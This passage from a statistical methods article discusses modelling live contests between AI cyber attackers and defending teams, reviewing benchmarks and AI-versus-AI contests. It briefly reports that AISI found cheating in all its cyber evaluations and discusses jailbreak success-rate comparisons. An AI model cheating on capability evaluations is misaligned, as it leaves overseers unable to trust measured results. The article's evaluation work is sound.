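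Matches reveal little about the size of u. A pupil who gets the first question on a passage wrong still answers the others, so the correlation is visible, but an attacker that fails at stage 2 never attempts stage 3, and the match yields only the stage where it stopped. For one attacker against one team, suitable values of β_r can explain any distribution of stopping points without u. The estimate of its variance then depends on how the differences between attackers change from early to late stages, and on the assumed distributions. Organisers can learn more about u by moving a stopped attacker past the obstacle and letting the match continue. The later results then show whether poor results early in a match tend to be followed by poor results later.

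When each pairing meets only once, u also absorbs the pairing effect. Both are single amounts added to one match, so we can estimate at most the sum of their variances. The intervals for attackers and teams can still allow for both, but a large variance for u could mean either that attackers did better against particular teams or that they had good and bad days. Separating these explanations requires rematches, even when stages are recorded.

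The same chance events in a match affect detection time, eviction time and the stage the attacker reaches. A defender who happens to open the right log early detects the attack sooner and also stops it at an earlier stage. A model that combines stages and times should therefore include the match effect in every equation.

### Does partial progress predict a finished attack?

Recording stages helps to measure the ability to finish only if every stage depends on the same ability. Tutz's sequential model makes this assumption by using one ability for all steps, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a reason to doubt it. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, but then stalled. AISI notes that the curves can't show whether a stalled model lacked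 the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

CAISI's assessment includes a starker example from ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, from reaching the faulty code to running its own commands. Kimi K3 scored 32% but reached that last milestone on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. The score would therefore be a poor predictor of completed attacks, though it may summarize progress fairly.

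A responding team widens the gap because it is more likely to catch noisy attackers. The Last Ones has no penalty for actions that would set off an alert. Suppose a noisy attacker passes each of five stages with probability 0.95, and a quieter, slower one passes each with probability 0.85. Without defenders, they finish 77% and 44% of the time. If a team removes the noisy attacker after each stage with probability 0.4 and the quiet one with probability 0.1, they finish 6% and 26% of the time. Stage counts from the undefended network would have ranked the noisy attacker higher, although the quiet one finishes more often against defenders.

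Defenders may not try equally hard to stop the attacker at every stage. A team may concede the outer machines to concentrate on the domain controller, or watch an intruder for a while before acting. It would then look weak at stages 1 to 3 and strong at stage 4, so a single δ would describe it badly.

The most direct check is to run the same attackers on the same network with and without a responding team and compare how they rank. AISI has said it plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, which would make such comparisons possible, although automated defences aren't a human team. With only live matches, an analyst can estimate each attacker's ability separately for early and late stages and see whether the ranking changes. Another test is to fit the model to the early stages of some matches and predict which attackers finish in others. If those predictions are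 no better than ones based on the attackers' overall success rates, recording the stages adds little information.

Neither test will detect whether an attacker reached a stage by cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to read the logs and confirm how the attacker passed each stage before adding the result to the model.

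## How should a fitted model be checked and its results reported?

A program will produce estimates from almost any table of matches, so the analyst has to check how far to trust them. The best time to start checking is before the event, while the organisers can still change the schedule.

### Simulating the event first

The analyst chooses values for the effects, simulates results from them on the planned schedule, fits the model to those results and compares the estimates with the chosen values. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), a guide to building and checking statistical models, calls this fake-data simulation. It is arguably the only direct check on estimates of hidden quantities, because the analyst knows their true values only in simulated data.

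Suppose the true effects are the ones assumed earlier, with A at 1.2, B at 0, C at −1.2 and team D6 at 0.9. The schedule has only 18 matches, so we can calculate exactly what thousands of simulated events would show.

| True feature (invented values) | Share of events whose results show it |
|---|---|
| A is the best attacker (it wins the most matches outright) | 72% |
| The order is A, B, C (the win totals follow it, without ties) | 51% |
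| D6 is the strongest team (it keeps out all three attackers) | 36% |

The pooled estimates would also lie too close together. With the three standard deviations set at 1 logit, the estimate of A's advantage over C would average roughly 1.2 logits, half its true value of 2.4, and the estimate for D6 would average about 0.4. An organiser who needs to rank the attackers can therefore tell in advance that 18 matches aren't enough.

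One simulated event can't show that the method works, but it often reveals a blatant error, such as a reversed sign that makes D6 appear to be the weakest team. Repeating the simulation with different effects shows where the method fails, for instance when one attacker wins nearly everything. *Bayesian Workflow* points out that even a good result is only an upper limit on what we can learn from the real event. Real teams get tired, learn and have bad days, which the simulation leaves out.

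The priors need a similar check. *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (2017) recommends drawing effects from the priors, simulating data from them and looking through the simulated datasets one by one. If τ is 1 logit, about 38% of simulated teams have the same result in all three matches against average attackers, compared with 25% if all teams are equal. The uniform prior from 0 to 100, rejected earlier, would clearly fail this check.

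### Comparing replicated totals with the real ones

After fitting the model to the real matches, the analyst uses it to simulate replicates of the event, each from one posterior draw of all the effects. As *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) explains, these replicates include the uncertainty in the estimates, which simulating from a single best estimate leaves out. The analyst then compares a summary of the replicates with the same summary of the real event.

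The obvious summaries are the totals by attacker, team and scenario. To keep the arithmetic simple, the predictions below hold the effects fixed at the pooled estimates from the 18 invented matches.

| Total (invented data) | Observed successes | Predicted successes |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | 5 of 6 | 4.1 |
| Attacker B | 3 of 6 | 3.0 |
| Attacker C | 1 of 6 | 1.9 |
| Scenario S1 | 5 of 6 | 4.1 |
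| Scenario S2 | 3 of 6 | 3.0 |
| Scenario S3 | 1 of 6 | 1.9 |
| Teams D1, D2, D3 and D5 | 2 of 3 each | 1.7 each |
| Team D4 | 1 of 3 | 1.3 |
| Team D6 | 0 of 3 | 0.9 |

Every predicted total is within one success of the observed total, and chance alone shifts a six-match total by about one. But this check is easy to pass, because the model has an effect for each of these totals. If the attackers had fixed effects, maximum likelihood would make their predicted totals equal the observed ones, so the model would always pass.

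*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) describes checking a model with any summary the analyst chooses, and the useful summaries here measure things the model has no term for, such as learning. In the balanced order given earlier, attackers won two of the teams' first matches, four of their second and three of their third. The model predicts about three each time, so these results show no sign that teams improved. Another summary is the number of unbeaten teams. At least one team keeps out all three attackers in about 53% of the replicated events, so D6's unbeaten record is no reason to doubt the model.

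Predictions for single matches should be checked for calibration, meaning that results predicted with a probability of 0.8 should happen about 80% of the time. In six of the 18 matches, the model gives the attacker a probability of winning between 0.76 and 0.90, and the attackers won all six. If those probabilities were right, the attackers would win all six 25% of the time. The predictions may be a little too close to 0.5, but six matches are too few to tell.

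### Why fit statistics have little force here

Rasch programs report two standard measures of fit, called infit and outfit. Both start from the squared standardised residual of each match, where x is the result (1 or 0) and p is the predicted chance of success:

z² = (x − p)² / (p(1 − p))

Outfit is the plain average of z² over an attacker's or a team's matches. Infit is the same average with each match weighted by p(1 − p). Both should be near 1. Values above 1 mean the results are more erratic than the model predicts, and values below 1 mean they are less erratic.

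At even odds, z² is 0.25/0.25 = 1 whether the attacker wins or loses, so even matches provide no information about fit, although they provide the most about ability. In one-sided matches, a single unexpected result can dominate the average. If an attacker loses a match it had a 0.9 chance of winning, z² is 9, and that one result contributes 1.5 to an average over six matches.

*Detecting item misfit in Rasch models* (Johansson, 2025) quotes a rule of thumb that infit should lie within 1 ± 2/√n, where n is the number of people who answered a question. With 400 people, the range is 0.9 to 1.1. If n is instead the number of matches, the range is 0.18 to 1.82 for an attacker with six matches and runs from below zero to 2.15 for a team with three. Since infit can't be negative, no team with three matches could be flagged as too predictable under this rule.

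Johansson prefers to set cutoffs by simulation. The analyst fits the model, simulates many data sets from it and bases the cutoffs on the range of infit values they produce. He tested this on simulated tests of 20 questions, one of which mainly measured a different ability. With 250 people, infit flagged that question in 96.6% of runs when its difficulty matched the average person's ability, but in only 70.6% when it was 2 logits easier. He warns that samples below 500 are often too small. Simulated cutoffs would suit matches too, but they would be so wide that only gross misfit would fall outside them.

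A clean result therefore mostly reflects the size of the event. Smith, Rush and colleagues (2008) showed this in *Rasch fit statistics and sample size considerations for polytomous data*, using a nine-question depression questionnaire that more than 3,500 cancer patients had completed. They drew samples of different sizes from these responses and counted the questions whose answers were significantly too erratic by infit's t-statistic. They found none with 25 patients, one with 100, three with 400 and five with 1,600.

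Rasch analysts use correlations between residuals to look for a second kind of ability, but this check has the same limit. A and B have six teams in common, and a correlation based on six pairs has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level.

### Leaving out a team

All the checks so far use each result twice, once to fit the model and once to test it. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) mentions cross-validation as a way to avoid this. The analyst leaves out some results, fits the model to the rest and predicts the ones left out. Which results to leave out depends on what the organisers want to forecast.

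Leaving out one match at a time tests forecasts for teams already in the data. Suppose all attackers and scenarios are average and τ is 1. If the analyst leaves out D6's third match, D6's two earlier successful defences remain in the data, and the model gives D6 a 0.65 chance of stopping the third attacker. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) compares this kind of prediction to interpolation. Leaving out single matches suits forecasts of a rematch or an unplayed pairing, but it is a weak test of how well the model would predict results for a team that wasn't at the event.

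For that, the analyst leaves out all three of D6's matches, fits the model to the other 15 and computes

score for D6 = ln P(D6's three results | the other 15 matches)

With D6's results left out, the model treats D6 as a random draw from the same distribution as the other teams. The predicted chance that D6 stops any one attacker is 0.50, and the chance that it stops all three is 0.19. The latter is higher than 0.5³ = 0.125 because the same unknown strength affects all three results. The score for D6 is ln 0.19, or −1.66. Repeating this for every team and adding the six scores gives a total for comparing models, where higher is better.

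The ranking of models can reverse depending on whether they are judged on predicting new scores from the same people or scores from new people. Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh (2018), in *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models*, compared nine models of aptitude scores from 295 Dutch students, using a version of the same criterion for each kind of prediction. Two of the models were the best by the version for new students and the worst by the version for the same students. Merkle and colleagues add that several popular Bayesian programs typically provide the version for existing groups (here, the same students), and that many users don't realise this.

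Leaving out whole groups takes more computing because the analyst has to refit the model for every group. A common shortcut reweights the draws from the full fit instead. Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*, found that this often fails, because the full fit's estimate of a team's strength, such as D6's, already reflects the results that the model is supposed to predict. Averaging over the whole distribution of possible strengths made the shortcuts much more reliable. With six teams the analyst can refit the model every time and doesn't need a shortcut, but the averaging still matters.

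Six teams give only six scores. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020) suggests that the uncertainty of the comparison depends on the number of groups, not the number of observations, so more matches per team would hardly help. To test a forecast for a new team on a new network, the analyst has to leave out every match that involves either one. Predicting D6's match on S3 this way leaves ten matches for the fit, so an event of this size can barely support the test.

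### Three different success probabilities

"Attacker A succeeds 70% of the time" could mean at least three things. Suppose A's log-odds of success against an average team in an average scenario are 1, and team strength has a standard deviation of 1 on the same scale.

| Opponent (invented values) | How to calculate it | A's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| D6, with an estimated strength of 0.88 | Logit 1 − 0.88 = 0.12 | 0.53 |
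| An average team | Logit 1 | 0.73 |
| A new team | Average over all the teams it might be | 0.70 |

The chance against a new team is lower than against an average team because averaging over unknown values moves a probability towards one half, as it does with pairing effects.

The chances also vary widely around the average of 0.70. For the middle 95% of new teams, A's logit lies between 1 − 1.96 and 1 + 1.96, giving chances from 0.28 to 0.95. This range is more useful than the average to a company that wants to know how its own security staff would fare. However, it is calculated as if A's own logit were known exactly. If that logit has a standard error of 0.7, which is realistic after six matches with pooling, the range widens to 0.20–0.97.

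A report that gives only one of these figures should say which one it is. Ordinary AI tests have the same ambiguity. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from NIST, the American standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has a wider interval, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

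### Reporting the differences between attackers

After six matches at near even odds, the estimate of an attacker's ability has a variance of 4/6. The estimated difference between two such attackers has a variance of 8/6 and a standard error of about 1.15 logits. An estimated lead of 1 logit would have a 95% interval from −1.3 to 3.3. Each attacker would need about 63 even matches to give an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of that size.

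To get the whole distribution of the difference in ability between attackers A and B from a Bayesian fit, the analyst subtracts B's ability from A's within each posterior draw. This cancels errors that affect both attackers, such as an uncertain zero point. Separate intervals for A and B would include those errors and could overlap heavily even when the difference is clear.

For the invented matches, with the three standard deviations fixed at 1 logit, a normal approximation to the posterior gives these differences:

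| Difference (invented data) | Estimate in logits | 95% interval | Probability that the first is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 0.89 | −1.0 to 2.8 | 0.82 |
| B − C | 0.86 | −1.0 to 2.7 | 0.82 |
| A − C | 1.75 | −0.2 to 3.7 | 0.96 |

A's odds of success are thus 2.4 times B's by the best estimate, but they could plausibly be anywhere from about a third of B's to 16 times B's. The distribution also gives a probability of about 45% that A is better than B by more than 1 logit, and about 3% that B is better than A by that much.

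A ranking of A first, B second and C third would leave all this out. The probability that the whole order is right is only about 64%. Ranks also look the same whether the gap between two neighbours is 0.01 logits or 3, and they can put one attacker above another when the two are equally good. If two equally good attackers each play six even matches, their win totals differ 77% of the time, and 39% of the time they differ by at least two wins, as A's and B's do. If the organisers have promised a ranking, they can publish each attacker's probability of being the best alongside it.

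### Do the success rates measure the same thing?

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the two probabilities are worth comparing and each rate validly measures its own probability. The paper's examples are attempts to make language models break their rules, but both conditions also apply to matches.

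One published comparison has been criticised for counting one method as successful if any of 392 responses succeeded, while allowing its rival only one response. A method with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. Similarly, if organisers restart a match whenever attacker B crashes or gets stuck, and allow it up to three attempts, its chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.875. B would then seem 1.95 logits better than an equally able attacker allowed one attempt.

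Scoring errors can do the same. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that attackers truly beat half the time. An automatic scorer correctly scores 80% of the responses from each, yet the measured success rates average 0.60 and 0.46 because it makes different errors on each system. To produce these rates, it would have to recognise 90% of the real successes and count 30% of the failures as successes for the first system, compared with 76% and 16% for the second. If the same errors affected two equally able attackers in live matches, the attackers would appear almost 0.6 logits apart.

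A crossed model only partly addresses this objection. It corrects for differences in opponents and networks, which often make two success rates incomparable. But if one attacker gets extra attempts or a generous scorer in every match, that advantage raises its estimated ability. The organisers should therefore score every attacker by the same rule and allow each the same number of attempts. People who don't know which attacker played can then rescore a sample of each attacker's matches, and the organisers can publish the error rates separately for each attacker, much as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend.

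Some questions can be answered without a comparison. For example, one success against the strongest team, confirmed from the logs, proves that A can get past that team, whatever A's success rate is.

### Is ability more than a success rate?

Another objection is that the word "ability" can mislead readers. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that a latent ability, which analysts infer from results rather than observe directly, exists only as part of a particular model. It differs from average performance, and a different model defines a different ability. Readers who see "A: 0.88 logits" may take it for a fixed property of the software, like its file size.

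They tested how much the choice of analysis matters by applying four methods to the same results from seven open language models on eight tasks. The methods were average accuracy, item response theory (the family that includes the Rasch model) and two analyses that estimated separate skills. Accuracy and item response theory mostly put the models in the same order, but item response theory separated some models that accuracy could not. One model was equally accurate on two tasks but had a lower estimated ability on the task with easier questions. The two skill-based analyses gave different results for social reasoning. One of them attributed some wrong answers to a lack of world knowledge, and so gave the models markedly higher scores for social reasoning.

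In matches, too, the estimate for attacker E after a single win depended on the opponent, but E's success rate didn't. In a balanced event the two measures nearly always give the same order, so the distinction matters most when the schedule is uneven.

The fitted model is still preferable to plain success rates. As Jo and Wilson argue, an average also depends on a theory, namely that every question is equally informative about capability. For matches, that means counting a win over the weakest team the same as a win over the strongest, which is a worse assumption than additive effects. A sensible report gives the raw record beside the estimated ability and converts the ability into chances of success against stated opponents. Jo and Wilson also advise repeating the analysis under other plausible theories and explaining any differences. For matches, that could mean adding covariates or a second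 kind of ability.

Some researchers argue that prediction and clear interpretation complement each other, in reply to the view that a test only has to predict what happens in real use. Leaving whole teams out when fitting the model tests its predictions, but only for similar teams on similar networks. It can't show whether the results apply to a company's own staff on an ordinary working day.

A report also needs to define the attacker. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab, the subject of a test of AI agents is usually a language model combined with its scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and recover from errors, so the estimated ability partly reflects the scaffold. In live matches, it may also reflect the skill of the person operating the model.

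### What a report must state

NIST argues that evaluators should adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. For a model of live matches, the report should state:

- **The schedule.** List every match in the order played, including cancelled and restarted ones, with the exact version of each attacker, its scaffold, its budget and its human operators. Say whether the schedule is connected.
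- **The definition of success.** Give the rule, the time limit and the number of attempts, and say who scored the matches and how often a second scorer disagreed.
- **The priors.** Give the prior for every effect and every standard deviation, and say which effects are fixed.
- **The variance estimates.** Report the spreads among teams and among scenarios separately, with intervals, and say so if the program estimated either as zero.
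- **The sensitivity of the results.** Show how the differences between attackers and the forecasts for a new team change with other reasonable priors, and when the analyst leaves out each team in turn.

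## What have studies of AI systems done with such models so far?

Searches up to late 2026 found no published crossed or Rasch-type model fitted to live matches between AI attackers and human teams, though someone may have fitted one privately. They also found no public table listing each match's attacker, team, network and result, including for the collegiate defence competitions, where student teams have already faced AI agents. Without such a table, outsiders can't fit a model themselves.

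Some researchers have fitted models of this kind to AI systems working on fixed tasks with no opponent. Others have run contests between AI attackers and AI defenders but analysed the results with simpler statistics.

### Multilevel models of benchmark results

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents AISI's framework and software package for fitting Bayesian multilevel models to AI evaluations, and demonstrates it on three questions.

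| Question | Data | Structure of the model |
|---|---|---|
| How good is Claude 3.5 Sonnet at coding and at reasoning? | 1,257 coding and 6,768 reasoning items | Two domains drawn from one distribution |
| How does it compare with GPT-4o? | The same 8,025 items for each model, from four benchmarks | Benchmarks nested in domains, domains nested in models |
| Does more reasoning effort help on GAIA, the benchmark for AI agents? | 11,650 attempts by four models on 165 tasks | Models crossed with tasks |

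The nested structure is a strange choice for comparing Claude with GPT-4o, because both answered the same questions. Each language model gets its own effect for coding and, within that, its own effect for DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science problems. The equations have no term for how hard DS-1000 is for both. A model of attacker-defender matches built this way would give team D6 one strength against attacker A and a separate one against B, so A's failure against D6 wouldn't make B's failure against D6 count any less against B.

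The GAIA model is much closer to the one for matches:

logit P(success) = model + difficulty level + γ × reasoning effort + task

The model effect corresponds to attacker ability, the difficulty level and task effects together correspond to scenario difficulty, and no term represents a defender. Each language model made about ten attempts at each task in each setting, and on most tasks the attempts all succeeded or all failed. Luettgau and colleagues therefore added a beta-binomial term, as Nguyen and Fithian did for METR's data.

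They compared three versions of the model by WAIC, an estimate of how well a model would predict new data. The version with both reasoning effort and the beta-binomial term did best. The null model lacked both features, so its poor score could be due to either, though they take the comparison as evidence that reasoning effort matters. The estimated effects are better evidence. More effort helped o3-mini at all three levels of difficulty, and helped o1 on easy and medium tasks but not clearly on hard ones.

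Luettgau and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 only at the lowest reasoning effort setting, so their data contain no information about what more effort would do for these two models. They report that the effect of reasoning effort was not different from zero, but the estimates are near zero because the prior is centred there. A disconnected schedule of matches causes the same problem.

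### How much better than a t-test?

The paper compares its framework mainly with t-tests, the standard tests for a difference between two averages. On large data sets the two approaches mostly agree. A t-test found that GPT-4o beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on DS-1000 and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On DS-1000, the multilevel model gave 95% intervals of 0.47 to 0.53 for GPT-4o and 0.34 to 0.40 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On BoolQ, the intervals were 0.80 to 0.83 and 0.75 to 0.78. Unlike a finding of significance alone, the intervals show that the gap is larger on DS-1000.

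With as many items as Luettgau and colleagues had, the multilevel model hardly changes the uncertainty. For Claude's coding score of 0.47, the conventional 95% interval runs from 0.44 to 0.50 and the multilevel interval from 0.44 to 0.49. For reasoning, both run from 0.83 to 0.85. Luettgau and colleagues also argue that conventional error bars are too narrow and encourage overconfidence, but they compare conventional standard errors with the multilevel model's 95% intervals. A conventional 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average.

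Their point about averages is stronger. Claude scored 0.84 on reasoning, which had over five times as many items as coding, so the plain average over all items is about 0.78 and mostly reflects reasoning. The multilevel estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two domains. An attacker's plain success rate is skewed in the same way if most of its matches are on one easy network.

However, a t-test is a weak baseline. The paper objects that a paired t-test needs equal numbers of items in both groups, but coding and reasoning questions aren't paired, and an unpaired t-test doesn't need equal numbers. A logistic mixed model fitted by maximum likelihood can also handle unequal groups and more than two systems. Some of the advantages that the paper attributes to the Bayesian framework therefore come from multilevel regression, whether or not it is Bayesian.

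One of the paper's recommendations would be risky for matches. It treats two systems as performing equally well if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one attacker wins 3 of 6 matches and another wins 65 of 100. Their intervals are roughly 0.17 to 0.83 and 0.55 to 0.74, so they would count as equivalent. But the first interval is wide because that attacker has played so few matches, which is not evidence that the two are equal. Its true chance of winning could easily be 0.3.

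### Fewer than 20 data points

Luettgau and colleagues say that the framework gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, which would be very useful for live matches. The UK AI Security Institute's web summary of the paper, *HiBayES*, also presents smaller data sets and lower costs as a practical benefit. The only example is the GAIA study, which has ten attempts per task, but those belong to a data set of 11,650 attempts. The estimate for each task draws on 164 other tasks, and even the least-tested model made 789 attempts. An event with 18 matches in total would provide far less data. The paper also includes no simulation with known true values, so it doesn't show how accurate the estimates would be with so little data.

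Priors matter far more when there are few matches. For the spread among domains, and in the second example also among models and benchmarks, the paper uses a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 logits. Thousands of items can outweigh this prior, as the large gap between coding and reasoning shows, but 18 matches can't. If an analyst used it for the spread among teams in the simplified model for the invented data, D6's unbeaten record would have almost no effect. An average attacker's chance against D6 would be almost exactly 0.50, compared with 0.41 under a scale of 1. Anyone adapting the software to matches should therefore choose new priors and simulate from them first.

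### Agents and tasks on one scale

In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) fitted an ordinary Rasch model to results from a test of defensive skill. Eleven AI agents each made four attempts at 250 tasks. In each task, an agent had an hour to find and repair weaknesses that the researchers had planted in real software, without being told what or where they were. A repair passed if it blocked a fixed set of attacks and left the software working. The attacks didn't adapt to the repair, so the model needs only an ability for each agent and a difficulty for each task.

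Every agent attempted every task equally often, so the estimated abilities rank the agents in the same order as their raw pass rates. The model adds a common scale for agents and tasks. The agents fell into three tiers, with predicted chances of 77%, 61% and 42% of passing the task of median difficulty. Neighbouring tiers are a little under 0.8 logits apart.

The model placed 66 tasks above the ability of the strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, meaning that the agent would be expected to solve each of them less than half the time. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues refitted the model to 300 bootstrap samples (data sets redrawn at random from the original), the 95% interval for the number of such tasks was 48 to 78, which is wide for a benchmark with 44 attempts per task. By the usual approximation, the difficulty estimate for a task that matches the strongest agent's ability has a standard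 error of about 0.34 logits, so tasks near that level can be above it in one refit and below it in the next. The estimate for a defending team with three matches has a standard error of at least 1.15 logits before pooling, so a count of "teams the attacker would usually beat" would be much less certain.

Claude Opus 5.5 must have solved at least 14 of these 66 tasks at least once, because it failed all four attempts on only 52 of the 250 tasks.

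Four attempts per combination could also reveal whether particular agents suit particular tasks and how consistent each agent is, which single matches can't. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and Astra repaired 17 that Opus never did. Some of these differences are luck, but some may come from the fit between agent and task, the equivalent of a pairing effect. Astra was also more consistent, with the same result on all four attempts for 206 tasks compared with 184 for Opus, although their overall pass rates were only three points apart. A Rasch model has one ability per agent and treats the attempts as independent, so it has no term for either pattern. The published analysis doesn't add one, but all 4,400 attempts at the 100 public tasks are available to anyone who wants to fit a model that does.

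### What else the estimates absorb

Each agent in this benchmark is a language model with a scaffold, which the paper calls a harness. Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Gemini 4 Argon in Antigravity, while the other eight models all ran in OpenCode. The ability estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 therefore includes whatever Claude Code contributes, and no analysis of these results can separate the model's effect from the harness's. Running the three models in OpenCode as well would show how much of their lead remains when all the models use the same harness. The estimates also reflect willingness, because an attempt counted as a failure if the provider's safety filter refused the request.

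In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) fitted a Rasch model to 497 agents, built from 216 language models and 90 scaffolds, and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. They warn that an agent's estimated ability may also reflect the effectiveness of its scaffold, the tools available to it, and noise. Similarly, they warn that a task's estimated difficulty may also reflect strict scoring, the agents' familiarity with the task, noise, and whether the task can be solved at all.

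The same applies to matches. If a fault in the network stops the attackers' tools from working, the estimate of the scenario's difficulty will be too high. If a defending team had seen the network in an earlier competition, the estimate of its strength will be too high. More matches under the same conditions would make these estimates more precise but would not remove the error. The analyst has to vary the condition, for example by running the same attacker with two sets of tools, or find the fault in the logs.

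Krsteski and Meyer also show that a model can predict results well while getting one factor completely wrong. They measure prediction with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their fitted model had an AUC of 0.937. When they gave every task the same difficulty, the AUC was still 0.715, because differences between agents were enough to predict many results.

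The same thing happens with the 18 invented matches. If an analyst keeps the order of attackers A, B and C but treats all the teams as equally strong and all the scenarios as equally difficult, the AUC is still 0.80. A fairly good AUC for the whole model is therefore no evidence that its estimates of team strength are accurate.

Krsteski and Meyer mainly aimed to predict a task's difficulty from its description before any agent attempts it. Their best method ranked tasks with a correlation of 0.40 when it had trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.23 when the benchmark was new. A new network's documentation will therefore probably give an organiser only a rough guide to its difficulty at best.

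### What contests against a defender can separate

Fixed tasks provide no evidence about team strength because no team is defending. The table shows how fully AI attackers, human teams and scenarios are crossed in four sets of results from earlier sections.

| Results | Attackers | Defenders | Networks | What the results can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cybersecurity AI*, 23 contests | One model | The same model | 19 machines | Differences between machines |
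| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, defended open-source networks | One model | Two models in several arrangements | Two | Some differences between arrangements |
| Balassone and colleagues, 20 runs | One model imitating five groups | Two | Two | That one network was much harder to attack |
| Anthropic's 2025 qualifier | One human red team | Claude and student teams | Copies of one network, as is usual | Differences between defenders, if the red team treated them equally |

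None of these designs can estimate all three effects. The 20 runs come closest, because every imitated group met both defenders on both networks. But the network predicted every result, so the data are separated and cannot be used to compare the groups or the defenders. More runs on the same two networks would probably have the same problem. A network of intermediate difficulty would be more useful, since some attacks on it would succeed and others fail.

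### The 23 contests in more detail

In each of the 23 contests, two teams received identical machines and competed for 15 minutes. Each team had one agent defending its own machine and another attacking the opponent's, so the published table gives two attack results per contest, 46 in total. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

In 14 contests neither attacker gained a foothold, in four both did, and in five only one did. If the 13 successes had fallen at random among the 46 attacks, five or fewer contests would have had exactly one success only about 3% of the time. The machines therefore probably differed in difficulty, although anything else that both teams shared in a contest, such as a slow connection to the language model, would produce the same pattern. Only four machines appeared twice, which is too few to distinguish these explanations.

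The similarity within contests also affects the paper's main comparison, which found that defenders patched weaknesses more often than attackers gained a foothold (p = 0.019). The researchers treated the 46 teams as independent and argued that a paired analysis would only strengthen the result. But patching was also similar within contests, with both teams or neither succeeding in 16 of the 23. A t-test on patches minus footholds in each contest gives a p-value of about 0.03, which is still evidence of a difference but slightly weaker than the paper reported.

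A crossed model can't estimate Claude Sonnet 4's attacking ability or its defensive strength from these contests, because neither the attacker nor the defender ever changed. The overall foothold rate of 28.3% corresponds to a logit of −0.93, which combines μ with the model's attacking ability and defensive strength. A poor attacker facing a poor defender would therefore produce the same results as a good attacker facing a good one.

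Adding a second language model as both attacker and defender would allow comparisons. On each machine, each model would attack itself and the other, giving four combinations. At a success rate of 28%, each model would need to make nearly 80 attacks for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-logit difference in attacking ability, even if the machine difficulties were known. The researchers couldn't extend the data on the original platform, which closed in June 2025.

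Even that design wouldn't answer the paper's question of whether AI systems are better at attacking or defending. Comparing θ with δ is meaningless because each has its own zero point, set by convention. A crossed model can estimate how often one side wins on particular machines under a particular rule. That rate depends heavily on the rule, as the stricter definitions of defence showed.

The platform's official winner would be an even worse measure of attacking ability. Twelve contests were draws, and only three of the other 11 were won by capturing a flag. Most winning teams won by keeping their own services running better than their opponents did. People also stepped in to redirect the agents during some contests, so the results don't measure the software alone.

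### When the defence stops everything

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues varied the defence more. As earlier sections described, they set Claude Opus 4.6 against defending agents in different positions on networks of six and 30 machines. They also repeated each arrangement with a second defending model, alias2-mini, which is small enough for an organisation to run on its own hardware. Both defenders faced the same attacker on the same networks, so any difference in their strength should have been visible.

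The two defenders had almost identical results, and neither lost a flag when the defence covered every machine. The researchers conclude that the smaller model matched the larger one, but zero losses set only a lower limit on each defender's strength. One could be several logits stronger than the other, and this attacker would still capture no flags from either.

The same study also has evidence that the defenders differ in strength. On a commercial range that imitates a company, the attacker compromised 11 of 13 machines when alias2-mini was defending, the same as with no defender. Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%. An additive model can explain both sets of results without a separate effect for particular defenders on particular networks, because a difference in defender strength is visible only where the attacker has some chance of success against at least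 one of the defenders.

The complete defences on the larger network also blocked traffic so thoroughly that every server became unreachable, which a flag count doesn't measure. This would be a poor defence for a company whose customers need to reach its website, and it would count as a failure under the stricter rules in the 23 contests. Under such a rule, some of these runs would no longer be perfect defences, and the estimates of strength might become finite.

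The attackers' side has the opposite problem. The researchers tried alias2-mini as an attacker on eight undefended networks, and it captured none of the 164 flags, compared with 67 for Claude Opus 4.6. Maximum likelihood would therefore estimate its ability as minus infinity. It would presumably fail every time on the defended networks too, so it would be useless as a second attacker there. The best addition would be an attacker close to Claude Opus 4.6 in ability, playing several runs against a defence that stops some attacks but not all. Each run should count as one match, however many flags it involves.

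### Matches that include people

Anthropic's entries in collegiate defence competitions do include people, but with the roles reversed. Claude defended a network, and a human red team attacked both it and the student teams. Such results could show how Claude's defensive strength compares with that of the student teams. They don't measure any AI attacker's ability, and they can't separate the red team's ability from the network's difficulty because neither varied.

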